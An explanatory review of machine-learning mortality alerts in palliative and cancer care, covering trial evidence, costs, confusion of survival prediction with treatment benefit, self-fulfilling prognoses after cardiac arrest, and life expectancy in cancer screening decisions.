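The largest increase in recorded conversations comes from a before-and-after comparison, which is a weaker kind of study. *Machine Learning for Targeted Advance Care Planning in Cancer Patients* (Patel, Mara and colleagues, 2024) looked at patients on a cancer ward at Duke University Hospital before and after staff began emailing the care team about those at high risk of death. The share of patients with a recorded advance care planning conversation rose from 2.3% of 88 patients before the change to 80.5% of 77 patients after it.

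Much of that rise may come from better record-keeping rather than more conversations. In the earlier period, 29.5% of the patients went from hospital to hospice and 27.3% changed their instructions to refuse resuscitation, and neither should happen without a serious conversation. Doctors were probably holding many conversations that they did not document in the part of the medical record the researchers searched, which the emails later asked them to use. The share of emails followed by a note also fell, from 100% in the first three and a half months to 44.4% by August 2021, less than a year after the launch.

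Chi, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* that a documented goals-of-care discussion was about five times as likely after hospitals in St Louis began notifying doctors of a high predicted risk of death. The hospital group, BJC HealthCare, then extended the programme to eight hospitals and added training and more palliative care staff. Saleska, Moore and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving End-of-Life Care through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* that discussions rose from 1.2% of hospital encounters in 2021 to 6.7% in 2024. Clinicians answered 93% of the alerts, perhaps because a staff member at each hospital organised the messages.

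BJC's ratio of actual to expected hospital deaths fell by 32% over the same period, but this does not show that the conversations saved lives. The ratio can fall because more patients leave for hospice before they die, or because fuller records make patients look sicker, which raises the number of expected deaths. There was also no comparison group, so other changes in the hospitals could explain the fall.

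### From more conversations to better care

Four of these studies also followed what happened to patients near death. The table lists the figures without the new system first, then the figures with it.

| Study | Cancer drugs in last 14 days of life | Other care near death | Patients' quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manz and colleagues, Pennsylvania | 10.4%, 7.5% | No clear change in hospice use, intensive care or deaths in hospital | Not measured |
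| Takvorian and colleagues, Pennsylvania | Counted only within a combined measure | No clear change in the combined measure of aggressive care | Not measured |
| Parikh and colleagues, Tennessee | 16.1%, 6.5% | No clear change in very late hospice entry | No improvement |
| Patel and colleagues, Duke | Not measured | No clear change in hospice use, intensive care or resuscitation orders | Not measured |

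The reduction in late cancer treatment is the most promising result, but it rests on few patients. In Pennsylvania, only 24 patients who died under usual care had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks. The odds of late treatment were about 30% lower with the alerts in the raw figures and 75% lower after the researchers adjusted for clinic and time period, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the adjustment. Among the patients the algorithm had flagged, the rate fell from 8.3% to 7.2%, which could be chance. The Tennessee figures rest on 20 patients across both groups. Quality of life there is also uncertain because only 78 patients completed a follow-up questionnaire.

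Less chemotherapy is also an imperfect measure of better care. Of the 1,166 patients who answered Takvorian and colleagues' questionnaire, 88% wanted to know "all the details" and 62% were willing to go through "everything" for a chance to live longer. Some of these people may have wanted treatment in the last two weeks of life. None of the four studies checked whether patients received the care they had asked for.

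The Duke researchers suggest that some of their conversations were rushed, badly timed or poorly recorded. Many came late, since 48% of the patients in the second period died within 30 days of leaving hospital. In *Advance Care Planning Boosted with Machine Learning Models* (Kusterbeck, 2025), Jessica Ma, one of the researchers, says more work is needed to learn why so many additional conversations made no clear difference to care. The study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit, such as an increase in hospice use.

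### The dispute over advance care planning

In 2021, the palliative care physicians Sean Morrison, Diane Meier and Robert Arnold argued that, despite decades of effort and research, advance care planning does not achieve its main aim of matching care to a patient's goals. Planning assumes that people can foresee what they will want in circumstances they have never experienced, that someone will record their wishes accurately, and that doctors will find the record and be able to apply it. Real decisions near death are usually more complicated than the ones people imagined. The three physicians wanted hospitals to do more to prepare clinicians and surrogates to make good decisions when the time comes.

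Defenders of planning replied that it should not be judged by whether care matched a person's goals, because that is hard to measure and planning can have other benefits, such as helping a surrogate feel prepared and easing a family's guilt afterwards. They also saw no need to choose between planning ahead and deciding well at the time, since a surrogate who has heard a patient's views is better placed to decide.

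Manz and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial of the conversation guide that the Pennsylvania clinicians used. The guide eased patients' anxiety and depression, but the trial did not show that it brought their care closer to their goals, so each side can cite the trial. The observational studies that Patel and colleagues cite are more favourable, linking recorded preferences to care that matches those preferences. But people who write down their wishes may be better at getting doctors to follow them, which could explain the link.

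The criticism applies more to some alerts than to others. City of Hope's first alert led to a form for future use, the kind of planning that Morrison, Meier and Arnold doubted most. An alert that prompts an oncologist to ask a patient whether another round of chemotherapy is worth having is much closer to what they recommended.

### Why risk of death is a poor stand-in for need

An alert based on risk of death will miss people who need help but are not about to die. Someone with heart failure may be breathless and frightened for years. A person with early dementia may live for a decade but lose the ability to make decisions within two years, so clinicians should ask about their wishes now, while the one-year risk is low. The alert may also flag a very high-risk patient who already has a palliative care team, a named surrogate and a clear plan. Vu and colleagues suggest predicting when a patient's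 health will start to deteriorate, which often matters more for the timing of palliative care than the date of death.

Some developers have tried to measure need more directly. The Tennessee algorithm adds up risk factors taken from national palliative care guidelines. Even so, oncologists' most common reason for opting out was that the patient's symptoms or loss of function were not yet severe enough. The developers of the Mayo hospital tool instead trained it on records of which patients had received palliative care consultations, according to a Canadian technology review by Xie and Butcher. Such a tool can find people at low risk of death who may still benefit, but it also learns from past referral habits. If doctors rarely referred people with lung disease, the tool may rate such people as not needing referral.

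Need is also hard to estimate by computer because much of the relevant information is missing from the record. In Mayo's primary care trial, palliative care specialists reviewed the records and accepted only 18% of the cases the need-based algorithm flagged. They deferred many of the others, for example because a conversation about care had recently taken place or because the patient's symptoms were already under control.

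### How staff time limits the benefit

Every alert uses time that a clinician could spend on another patient. Of the 23 social workers who answered a survey at City of Hope, ten said a regular list of all high-risk patients would be helpful but they lacked the time to act on it consistently. The Pennsylvania trial dealt with this by limiting each list to six names.

Taseen and Ethier (2021), in *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, worked out what alerts could achieve when time is short. They used records from two hospitals in Sherbrooke, Quebec, and treated a recorded decision about resuscitation as a sign that a goals-of-care discussion had taken place. They measured the value of an alert by its net benefit:

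Net benefit = share of stays with a useful discussion − (share with an unneeded discussion × exchange rate).

A discussion counted as useful if the patient died within a year and as unneeded otherwise. The exchange rate is the harm of an unneeded discussion relative to the benefit of a useful one. The researchers inferred it from what doctors already did. Suppose that in 1,000 hospital stays, doctors hold 120 useful discussions and 240 unneeded ones. They are acting as if one useful discussion justifies two unneeded ones, which gives an exchange rate of 0.5. The net benefit of usual care is then 0.120 − (0.240 × 0.5), or zero.

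Suppose an alert adds 10 useful discussions and 10 unneeded ones per 1,000 stays. The net benefit rises to 0.130 − (0.250 × 0.5) = 0.005, or five useful discussions per 1,000 stays after subtracting for the time spent on unneeded ones. If the alert adds 10 useful discussions and 30 unneeded ones, the net benefit is −0.005. Both alerts reach ten more dying patients, but by the doctors' own standard, the time lost to unneeded discussions under the second alert outweighs the benefit of the useful ones.

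Taseen and Ethier compared four models in Sherbrooke. All four ranked patients fairly well, with c-indexes from 0.79 to 0.86, but only two had a higher net benefit than usual care. One reason is that doctors had already recorded a decision in 69% of hospital stays by patients in their last year of life, and identifying a patient whose wishes are already on record adds nothing.

With alerts for 10% of hospital stays, the best model needed 5.4 alerts to produce one additional useful discussion, and the worst needed 10.9. These figures assume that every alert leads to a discussion. If doctors responded to only 44% of alerts, as in the last month of the Duke study, the best model would need about 12. However, the calculation gives no value to discussions with patients who live for more than a year, and many of them may be glad of one.

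### Prediction as a form of screening

Kathryn Huber, Matthew DeCamp and colleagues interviewed 45 palliative care providers at four US academic medical centres about these tools. As Kusterbeck (2025) reports in *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults*, the providers generally saw prediction as "screening" for the end of life. From the interviews, the researchers drew four principles:

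- the use of a tool should rest on evidence
- it should take account of opportunity cost, meaning what else staff could do with the time and money
- it should distribute costs and benefits fairly
- it should respect persons and their dignity.

To justify a cancer screening programme, doctors have to show that the test finds cancers, that finding them early helps people, and that the benefit outweighs the harm of false alarms. By that standard, the evidence for mortality alerts is incomplete, because the trials show that alerts lead to more conversations and referrals but provide little evidence about whether patients fare better.

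Opportunity cost and fairness can conflict. A hospital gets the most from a small palliative care team by sending it to the patients for whom the model works best, who may be people with cancer and long medical records. Huber also points out that specialists are scarce in rural and underserved areas, where an alert may identify a need that nobody can meet. To protect patients' dignity, she warns clinicians against focusing too much on the score and neglecting quality of life, family and spiritual needs. DeCamp asks whether everyone with access to the medical record should see the score, or only the palliative care team. A surgeon or ward manager who sees a high score may use it for decisions unrelated to conversations about care.

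### Who gains when care near death costs less

Hospitals and insurers can save money when patients choose less treatment. *Spending Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Communication Nudges in Oncology* (2024) covers 1,187 high-risk patients from the first Pennsylvania trial who later died. After adjustment, average spending in the last six months of life was about $75 a day lower in the alert group, or $13,747 per patient and $13 million in total. More than half of the saving came from cancer drugs. Spending on hospital stays and hospice did not clearly differ between the groups.

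The conversations probably did not produce all of this saving. Only 38% of the patients had one on record, and their spending fell by about $38 a day after the conversation, half the average saving for the whole group. That comparison is rough, because costs often rise as death approaches. Ravi Parikh, an oncologist and one of the researchers, told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the university, that the saving was larger than he had expected and that other events, such as the COVID pandemic, might explain part of it. He also said that savings appeared whether or not a conversation took place.

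Parikh noted that the clinics probably still had subtle incentives to give chemotherapy, because many were paid for each service. An alert there may protect patients from treatment they don't want. A hospital that keeps part of what it saves has the opposite incentive, to give less treatment.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, calculated the savings before it tried such a tool. According to Fierce Healthcare, it estimated that raising one hospital's hospice referral rate from 3.7% to 4.2% would mean 15 more referrals a year and save $411,825, or about $27,000 per referral. Open Minds' *Mass General Brigham ACO Pilot Of Smart Hospice AI Tool* reports that the tool led to 17 additional referrals in six months. An ACO, or accountable care organisation, is a group of providers that can share the savings when its Medicare patients cost less. By January 2024, four of the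 17 patients were in hospice, seven were considering it, two had not yet discussed it and four had died without it. These figures do not suggest that staff rushed people into hospice.

Commercial interest is also growing. In 2026, Healthcare Innovation's *Mayo Clinic, Bayesian Health Develop Solution to Expand Palliative Care Access* described a product for hospital patients whose selling points include fewer readmissions. Some researchers have financial ties to insurers. In disclosures published by the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) for the Pennsylvania spending analysis, Parikh reported consulting for Humana, a large US health insurer, and receiving research funding from it. These ties are a reason for independent teams to repeat the work, but they are not evidence that the results are wrong.

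Some palliative care staff told Hamer and colleagues they feared that insurers would refuse treatment because of a score, but none of these cases involves such a refusal. It is also not wrong for care to cost less when patients have chosen it. The danger is that a hospital will judge its alerts by the savings and stop checking what patients chose. Some well-informed patients will ask for more treatment, so a hospital that records only hospice referrals and cancelled chemotherapy cannot tell whether its clinicians are listening to patients.

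## Using survival estimates to choose treatment

Conversations about care often lead to a decision about whether to start, continue or stop a treatment. A survival estimate is not enough to make that decision, because patients with a poor outlook can still gain a lot from treatment and patients with a good outlook can gain almost nothing.

### Predicted survival and the effect of treatment

An ordinary survival model estimates

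P(survive | features),

the chance of survival for people with the same recorded features, under whatever mix of treatments their doctors chose. To decide on a treatment, a doctor needs to compare

P(survive | features, if treated) with P(survive | features, if not treated).

"If treated" means what would happen if everyone with those features had the treatment, including people whom doctors would normally leave untreated. The difference between the two probabilities is the treatment's effect on survival.

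A clinic that reserves chemotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival could give it to the people it helps least. Suppose that in one group of patients, 30% would live for six months with chemotherapy and 10% without it. In a second group, 80% would live that long with chemotherapy and 78% without it. Survival is much higher in the second group, but chemotherapy helps only 2 more people in every 100 live for six months, compared with 20 more in the first group.

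The two kinds of estimate need different data. To estimate P(survive | features), developers need only the patients' features and dates of death. The best source for estimating survival with and without a treatment is a randomised trial, because chance decides who gets the treatment and the two groups start out alike. In ordinary medical records, doctors chose who got the treatment, often for reasons that also affect survival. An oncologist is more likely to offer chemotherapy to someone who walks into the clinic than to someone who can't get out of bed, so the treated patients would probably live longer even if the drug did nothing. To correct for this confounding, researchers need a record of every such reason, and of when each patient started and stopped treatment.

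Developers often take shortcuts instead, and *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) explains why these fail. One shortcut is to include treatment as an input to the model. A model built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand gives one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If a user changes the entry to "no tablets", her predicted risk falls to 8%. Stopping the tablets on that basis would be a mistake. Doctors prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include and which probably explains the higher risk.

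Other developers use only the records of treated patients. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 studies used data only from patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

Predicting survival without accounting for treatment can be just as dangerous. Researchers once hoped to use a model that predicted death from pneumonia to identify low-risk patients who could stay at home. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated such patients intensively and most had done well. Sending them home would have deprived them of the care that kept their risk low.

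Tests on past patients do not reveal these errors. *From algorithms to action* (2022) points out that a validation study shows that a model is accurate under the old way of choosing treatments, but the model is meant to change how doctors choose. Larger datasets or more powerful algorithms will not help if the reasons for treatment are missing from the record.

### A model for the next line of cancer treatment

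Oncologists call each successive course of cancer drugs a line of therapy, and they often start a new line because the last one has stopped working. Chalkidis, McPherson and colleagues (2022), in *Development of a Machine Learning Model Using Limited Features*, built a model for use at that point. The team came from Hitachi, the technology company that funded the work, and from the University of Utah and its Huntsman Cancer Institute. They used the records of 4,192 adults with advanced solid tumours, who started 7,056 new lines between them. The patient died within six months after 18% of first lines and 42% of fifth lines.

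The model has 45 inputs, including age, pain score, laboratory results, the type of cancer, where it has spread and how many lines of treatment the patient has had. The strongest predictor was albumin, a blood protein that tends to fall in serious illness. Information about the cancer itself added little, since removing the type of cancer and the sites of spread lowered the AUC only from 0.80 to 0.78.

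A fuller version also used past palliative care consultations, the third strongest predictor. The researchers left them out of the 45 predictors because they wanted the tool to prompt such consultations.

If the model gives a patient less than a 30% chance of living for six months, it labels the chance of survival "low". In an article for Hitachi, Chalkidis explains that the team chose the cut-off to match how its clinicians thought about prognosis, so that about one in three patients with the label would still be alive at six months. In every 1,000 decisions to start a new line, the published results imply that

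- 85 patients get the "low" label, of whom 56 die within six months and 29 live longer
- 915 patients do not get it, of whom 173 die within six months.

The label therefore misses about three-quarters of the deaths. Chalkidis and colleagues accepted this because they cared more that the label was right when it appeared.

The survival probabilities used to assign the label were too low for the sickest patients. When the researchers lowered the cut-off to 10%, about 27% of the patients below it survived for six months, compared with the fewer than 10% expected from a well-calibrated model. A doctor who wants to give a patient a number should use the observed survival rate of one in three, not the model's percentage.

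In the original study, the researchers repeatedly trained the model on 70% of the treatment decisions and tested it on the rest. They split the data by decision rather than by patient, so the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. *External validation of a machine learning model to predict 6-month mortality* (Chalkidis, McPherson and Beck, 2023) describes a further test on later decisions, from June 2020 to April 2022. These came from the same institution, although "external" usually suggests another hospital, and some of the patients had also been in the original data.

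Kennedy's *ML Model Accurately Predicts 6-Month Mortality Risk for Cancer Patients* reports an AUC of 0.80 for 2,613 decisions by 1,822 patients. The "low" label appeared on 8.7% of the decisions. From her figures, about 64% of those with the label were followed by death within six months, close to the original 66%. The model therefore stayed accurate over time at one centre, where nine in ten of the original patients were White, but its accuracy elsewhere is unknown.

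### What a "low chance" label can do to the choice

Every patient in both datasets had started the new treatment. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that the model's predictions therefore assume that treatment goes ahead. They have no estimate of how long the same patients would live without it, so nobody can work out from the model how much survival time the treatment would add.

The model also gives the same estimate whichever drug the oncologist has in mind, whether an immunotherapy infusion or a harsh combination of chemotherapy drugs. It is least reliable for people whom oncologists usually advise against treatment, because the few such patients in the data were probably fitter than their records suggest.

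An estimate of survival with treatment can still set a limit on the benefit. If only 3% of patients would be alive at six months with treatment, then treatment can raise six-month survival by 3 percentage points at most. But about 34% of patients with the "low" label were alive at six months, so the benefit could be much larger. The label and the model's accuracy would be the same whether treatment helped few of these patients or many. If 30% would have lived that long anyway, treatment helped 4 in every 100, but if only 5% would have, it helped 29.

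A patient or doctor could easily take "low chance of survival" to mean "low chance that treatment will help". The doctor might then stop offering treatment options, or the patient might turn down a treatment that would have given them several more months. Conversely, a patient who isn't given a low estimate may assume that treatment is worthwhile, even if they would live just as long without it and avoid the side effects.

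The researchers meant the estimate to support shared decisions and earlier palliative care, and were also developing a display for clinicians and patients. Among the patients who got the label and died within six months, only 51% had a palliative care referral and 15% a hospice referral, while 60% went into hospital. These figures are a good reason to offer palliative care alongside the next treatment, but they don't show that the treatment was a mistake.

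In *Development and Application of a Machine Learning Approach*, Elfiky, Pany and colleagues (2018) predicted death within 30 days for 26,946 patients starting chemotherapy, and suggested that the predictions might guide decisions about whether to start it. Such a model can identify patients who are likely to die soon despite chemotherapy, but its predictions don't show whether the drugs delayed those deaths, hastened them or made no difference.

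### How a prediction can make itself come true

A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely by changing care. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients in intensive care will die, but 20 of them would recover if treatment continued. If doctors continue treating all 100, 80 die and the model is 80% accurate.

Now suppose the doctors trust the model and withdraw treatment from 90 of the patients, regardless of their individual prospects, and all 90 die. About 2 of the 10 who stay on treatment recover. About 98 patients have died, so the model appears 98% accurate. Its apparent accuracy is 18 percentage points higher because 18 of the patients taken off treatment would have recovered if they had stayed on it.

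This does not show in the records. Each of the 90 charts contains a poor prognosis, a decision to stop treatment and a death, as would the chart of a patient with no chance of recovery. If developers train their next model on these records, it will predict a 2% chance of survival for similar patients, and doctors will then have what looks like stronger evidence for stopping treatment.

Survival predictions can matter even when their effect on treatment is small. In cancer care, a doctor who expects a patient to do badly may choose a lower dose or fewer cycles of chemotherapy. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor predicted outcome from aggressive treatment that doctors expect to be futile.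 They also warn that when a group's predicted survival is low because of poor past care, doctors may respond by withholding effective treatment, which would perpetuate the effects of that care.

### Harm that accuracy checks miss

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can harm patients and still rank them as well as before, or better, once doctors start using it. In their setting, a model *f* predicts each patient's chance of a good outcome from one yes-or-no feature *X*, and doctors treat only patients whose prediction is above a threshold. The model is harmful if, for some group with *X = x*,

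P(survive | X = x) after launch < P(survive | X = x) before launch.

It is self-fulfilling if

AUC after launch ≥ AUC before launch.

The proof assumes that doctors treated everyone or no one before the model was introduced, that they treat only one of two groups afterwards, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with a good outlook, the model's AUC cannot fall. If those doctors used to treat everyone, the patients who lose the treatment will do worse.

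For example, a hospital might want to give radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer because of the side effects, and use a model to select those likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital would stop treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital would be withholding it from the patients it helped.

Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When the hospital treats everyone, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing tumours live for six months, and the AUC is 0.60. When it stops treating the fast-growing tumours, only 20 of those patients live that long, while the other group still has 60 survivors. The 20 additional deaths make the model better at separating the groups, and the AUC rises to 0.71.

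In this simple setting, only one group's treatment changes, so a change in the AUC shows whether that group did better or worse. Whether a rise means better or worse outcomes depends on what doctors did before and whom they treat now.

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
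| Treat no one | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

A hospital that withdrew a model whenever its AUC fell would therefore sometimes withdraw one that was helping.

Calibration is no better as a safety check. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived after the launch, so its calibration got worse. It would also have got worse if a change in treatment had raised their survival to 60%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after launch, doctors either changed no one's treatment or changed it only where it made no difference to the outcome. A model that is well calibrated before launch will therefore become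 less well calibrated if its use improves survival.

In this proof, "harm" means only a worse predicted outcome. A patient may reasonably accept a shorter life to avoid the side effects of radiotherapy. The proof also assumes a much simpler setting than a hospital, where doctors already treat some patients and not others, and often overrule a model. Simulations produced harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. This makes the problem plausible in practice, but does not show how common it is.

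### Coma after cardiac arrest

The most detailed evidence comes from intensive care and concerns doctors' own prognoses more than computed ones. Many people remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. If doctors expect severe brain damage, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support. The patient usually dies soon afterwards, so nobody finds out whether they would have woken up.

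Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients at one US centre. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 either left hospital still unresponsive or met the criteria for brain death. The other 1,431 died without anyone learning what full treatment could have achieved. Of those, 867 died after withdrawal of life support, although the paper's abstract describes all 1,431 deaths this way. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them because doctors may have held back some treatments.

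Thirty-eight experts reviewed the 1,431 cases in groups of three or four. Each expert independently estimated the patient's chance of recovery if life support had continued. Recovery meant waking and leaving hospital alive, even if the patient would have depended on others for care.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert put it this high | All the experts did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (64%) | 227 patients (16%) |
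| 5% or more | 443 patients (31%) | 70 patients (5%) |
| 10% or more | 203 patients (14%) | 18 patients (1%) |

The paper emphasises the 64% figure, which is the one most likely to mislead. It includes any patient whom even one expert gave at least a 1% chance of recovery, so it would have been higher with more experts per case. The typical estimate was below 1%. If the experts were right, most of these patients would have died anyway, but some would have recovered.

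The experts could also have been too pessimistic. They had learned to judge prognosis in hospitals where a death after withdrawal seems to confirm that the doctors were right, and they knew how each of these patients had died. Elmer and colleagues tested them on 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no expert put the chance of recovery at 25% or less. So the experts could recognise patients who were likely to do well, but nobody can test their estimates for the patients who died.

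The timing of withdrawals is also a concern. A quarter of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis came within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest. Among the patients who eventually woke, more than half were still in a coma at 37 hours, and a quarter took longer than 91 hours to wake.

Withdrawing life support can be acceptable even when the patient has a small chance of recovery. A surrogate may know that the patient would not have wanted weeks of intensive care for a slim chance of surviving with severe disability. Elmer and colleagues do not judge individual decisions. They are concerned that surrogates need a reliable prognosis, but doctors have difficulty knowing how reliable their prognoses are because patients die after life support is withdrawn.

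Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used the same experts' estimates to examine how this affects prediction models. Their data covered 2,497 patients from the same centre, and the outcome with continued treatment was unknown for 1,429 of them.

Developers have no good way to handle those patients. Counting them all as failures to recover gives a recovery rate of 29%, and the model partly learns when doctors tend to give up. Leaving them out gives a rate of 68% among the rest, and the model learns from a group in which recovery is common. As a compromise, Shen and colleagues trained models on the known outcomes and also, to varying degrees, pulled the predictions for the other patients towards the experts' average estimates.

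The table compares three of their models. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so a lower score is better.

| How the researchers trained the model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from the experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.88 | 0.12 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderate pull towards the experts | 0.88 | 0.23 | 12 percentage points |
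| Strong pull towards the experts | 0.88 | 0.41 | 5 percentage points |

The three models perform equally well by AUC. Yet the first model gave far higher chances of recovery than the third for patients whose doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or who had died of other complications. A family could hear a hopeful or a hopeless estimate depending on a choice the developers made during training.

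Closer agreement with the experts came with much less accurate predictions of known outcomes. Giving every patient with a known outcome the same 68% chance of recovery would produce a Brier score of about 0.22, slightly better than the second model's score and much better than the third's. The third model's estimates were close to the experts' partly because it gave almost everyone a very low chance of recovery, including patients who all the experts thought had some prospect of recovering. Shen and colleagues do not recommend any of the models, and stress that the experts' estimates are informed guesses.

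### Remedies and their limits

Van Geloven and colleagues suggest, as one option, keeping ordinary survival models out of treatment decisions and using them only for care planning and psychological support. This is a sensible default but hard to maintain, because a patient who learns in a goals-of-care conversation that they have a low chance of living six months will remember it when the oncologist offers the next drug. Some of the alert trials even counted less chemotherapy near death as a success.

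A better tool for treatment decisions would estimate survival under each option. Randomised trials provide the best data for this, but they are often small and tend to exclude the frail patients for whom the decision is hardest. Hospital records cover more people, but they support these estimates only if they include everything that influenced both treatment and survival. An oncologist's impression that a patient "looks worse this month" may affect both but not be recorded. Developers can at least state in the model's documentation which treatments an estimate assumes.

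Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether using a model helps patients by randomly giving some clinicians access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Such trials are slow and expensive. When one isn't feasible, a hospital can track how treatment and survival change in each risk group after it starts using the model, although new drugs or policies introduced at the same time could explain the changes.

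Evaluators also need to know what clinicians did with the prediction. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) distinguishes between use of the model, the clinician's decision and the treatment the patient received. A clinician may see a prediction and ignore it, or choose a treatment that the patient never starts. Even when the treatment matches the model's recommendation, the clinician might have chosen it without the model.

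For patients in a coma, the most direct remedy is to wait. The protocol for a trial of temperature control after cardiac arrest, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, does not allow doctors to withdraw life support because of a presumed poor outcome before a formal assessment. An experienced physician assesses patients who are still in intensive care and not awake 72 hours after joining the trial. The physician does not know which treatment the patient received and gives no advice about withdrawal. Doctors may withdraw life support sooner if, for example, they learn of an advance directive that rules out further treatment, or if irreversible failure of several organs makes it unethical to continue.

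Waiting gives more patients time to wake, but some of the patients in Elmer's study who recovered took longer than 72 hours to do so. If a poor prognosis at that point leads clinicians to withdraw life support, no one can learn whether the prognosis was right. Waiting also means more days of intensive care for people who will not recover, and more days of uncertainty for their families. Elmer and colleagues note that early withdrawal against recommendations remains common, and that warning clinicians about bias seems to have little effect.

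## Preventive care when life expectancy is short

Seriously ill people also face decisions about diseases they may never get. A woman with advanced heart failure may receive a reminder that her mammogram is due. The scan could find a breast cancer that would take twelve years to kill her, but she may have only three years to live.

Cancer screening tests people who have no symptoms, and it can harm them within days. About one in ten people who take a stool test for hidden blood get a false positive result, which leads to worry and a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera). *Time lag to benefit after screening for breast and colorectal cancer* (Lee, Boscardin and colleagues, 2013) reports that about 3 in 1,000 colonoscopies cause a serious complication, such as a perforated bowel, major bleeding or death. The Society of General Internal Medicine (2024) cites a modelling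 estimate of 5 to 22 complications per 1,000 people and warns that harms may be more common in people who are older or severely ill. The benefit comes much later, because a cancer too small to cause symptoms usually takes years to kill.

Researchers measure this delay, called the time to benefit, by comparing deaths from the cancer in screened and unscreened groups and noting when a difference appears. The result depends on how large a difference they look for. Lee and colleagues pooled the major randomised trials and found that stool testing took 4.8 years to prevent one death from colorectal cancer per 5,000 people screened, and 10.3 years to prevent one per 1,000. For mammography, the figures were 3.0 and 10.7 years. They considered one death prevented per 1,000 a reasonable minimum, because serious harms affect between 3 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people screened.

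These results support a common rule that screening is worthwhile only for people likely to live another ten years, but the evidence is less precise than the rule. The 95% confidence interval for the time to benefit runs from 6.0 to 16.4 years for stool testing and from 4.4 to 21.6 years for mammography. The trials also tested repeated rounds of screening, so a single test would take longer to prevent as many deaths.

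Ten years is not the right cutoff for every test either. Kim, Cenzer and Graham (2025), in *Time to Benefit for Lung Cancer Screening*, found that lung cancer scans took 3.4 years to prevent one death per 1,000 people screened. A heavy smoker expected to live six more years might reasonably have a lung scan and skip a bowel test.

### A worked example: a man of 77 with heart failure

*Individualizing Life Expectancy Estimates for Older Adults Using the Gompertz Law* (Lee, Boscardin and colleagues, 2014) presents a survival calculator built using data on 11,701 Americans aged 50 and over. It adds up points for 12 facts about a person. A 77-year-old man who has heart failure and difficulty walking several blocks gets 4 points for his age and 2 each for his sex, his heart failure and his difficulty walking, for a total of 10. Of people with 10 points, a quarter die within 3.8 years, half within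 7.3 and three-quarters within 11.2.

The calculator assumes that the risk of death rises exponentially with age, unlike the constant risk in the earlier 12-month example. A curve that closely matches the three published figures is

S(t) = exp(−0.51 × (e^(0.117t) − 1)),

where *t* is in years. The table sets this curve beside the results of the stool-test trials.

| Years after screening starts | Men like him still alive | Colorectal cancer deaths prevented per 1,000 people screened |
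|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 0.3 |
| 10.3 | 30% | 1.0 |
| 15 | 9% | 2.3 |

Most of the benefit comes after most of these men have died. The last column also overstates the benefit, because the researchers left out deaths from other causes when they calculated it. If a prevented death counts only when the man would otherwise have lived long enough to die of the cancer, screening 1,000 men like him prevents roughly half a death in the first 10.3 years and about 0.8 in 15 years. This rough calculation assumes that the men have the same cancer risk as the people in the trials and benefit equally from treatment. The first round of tests alone would give about 100 of the 1,000 men a false positive.

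A doctor who followed the ten-year rule would advise him to stop. Lee and colleagues were less strict in their screening analysis. They would encourage screening for people with a life expectancy of more than ten years and discourage it for those with less than three to five. For people in between, like this man, they thought personal preferences should decide, and they warned against using their results to deny anyone a test.

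On the curve above, the man's risk of dying within a year is only about 6%, so a hospital alert based on one-year risk would probably not flag him. Doctors have had longer-range calculators for years but often don't use them. *Do functional status and Medicare claims data improve the predictive accuracy* lists possible reasons, including the time needed to enter the data and clinicians' discomfort about discussing the results. Models that draw on health records automatically would remove only the data-entry obstacle.

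Recent data on actual deaths are consistent with the worked example. *Colorectal Cancer and Mortality Risk Among Older Adults With vs Without Adenoma* (2026) covers 91,952 US veterans who had a colonoscopy before they turned 75. Some had an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous and for which doctors often recommend further colonoscopies. Over ten years, 0.5% of those with an adenoma and 0.4% of those without one died of colorectal cancer, while 47% to 48% died of something else. Among those with an adenoma, the risk of dying from another cause ranged from 34% for people who were not frail to 82% for the severely frail. Further colonoscopies could therefore have prevented at most about five deaths per 1,000 people with an adenoma, beyond any that later examinations had already prevented. Almost all the veterans were men, and the figures don't apply to people who have never had a colonoscopy.

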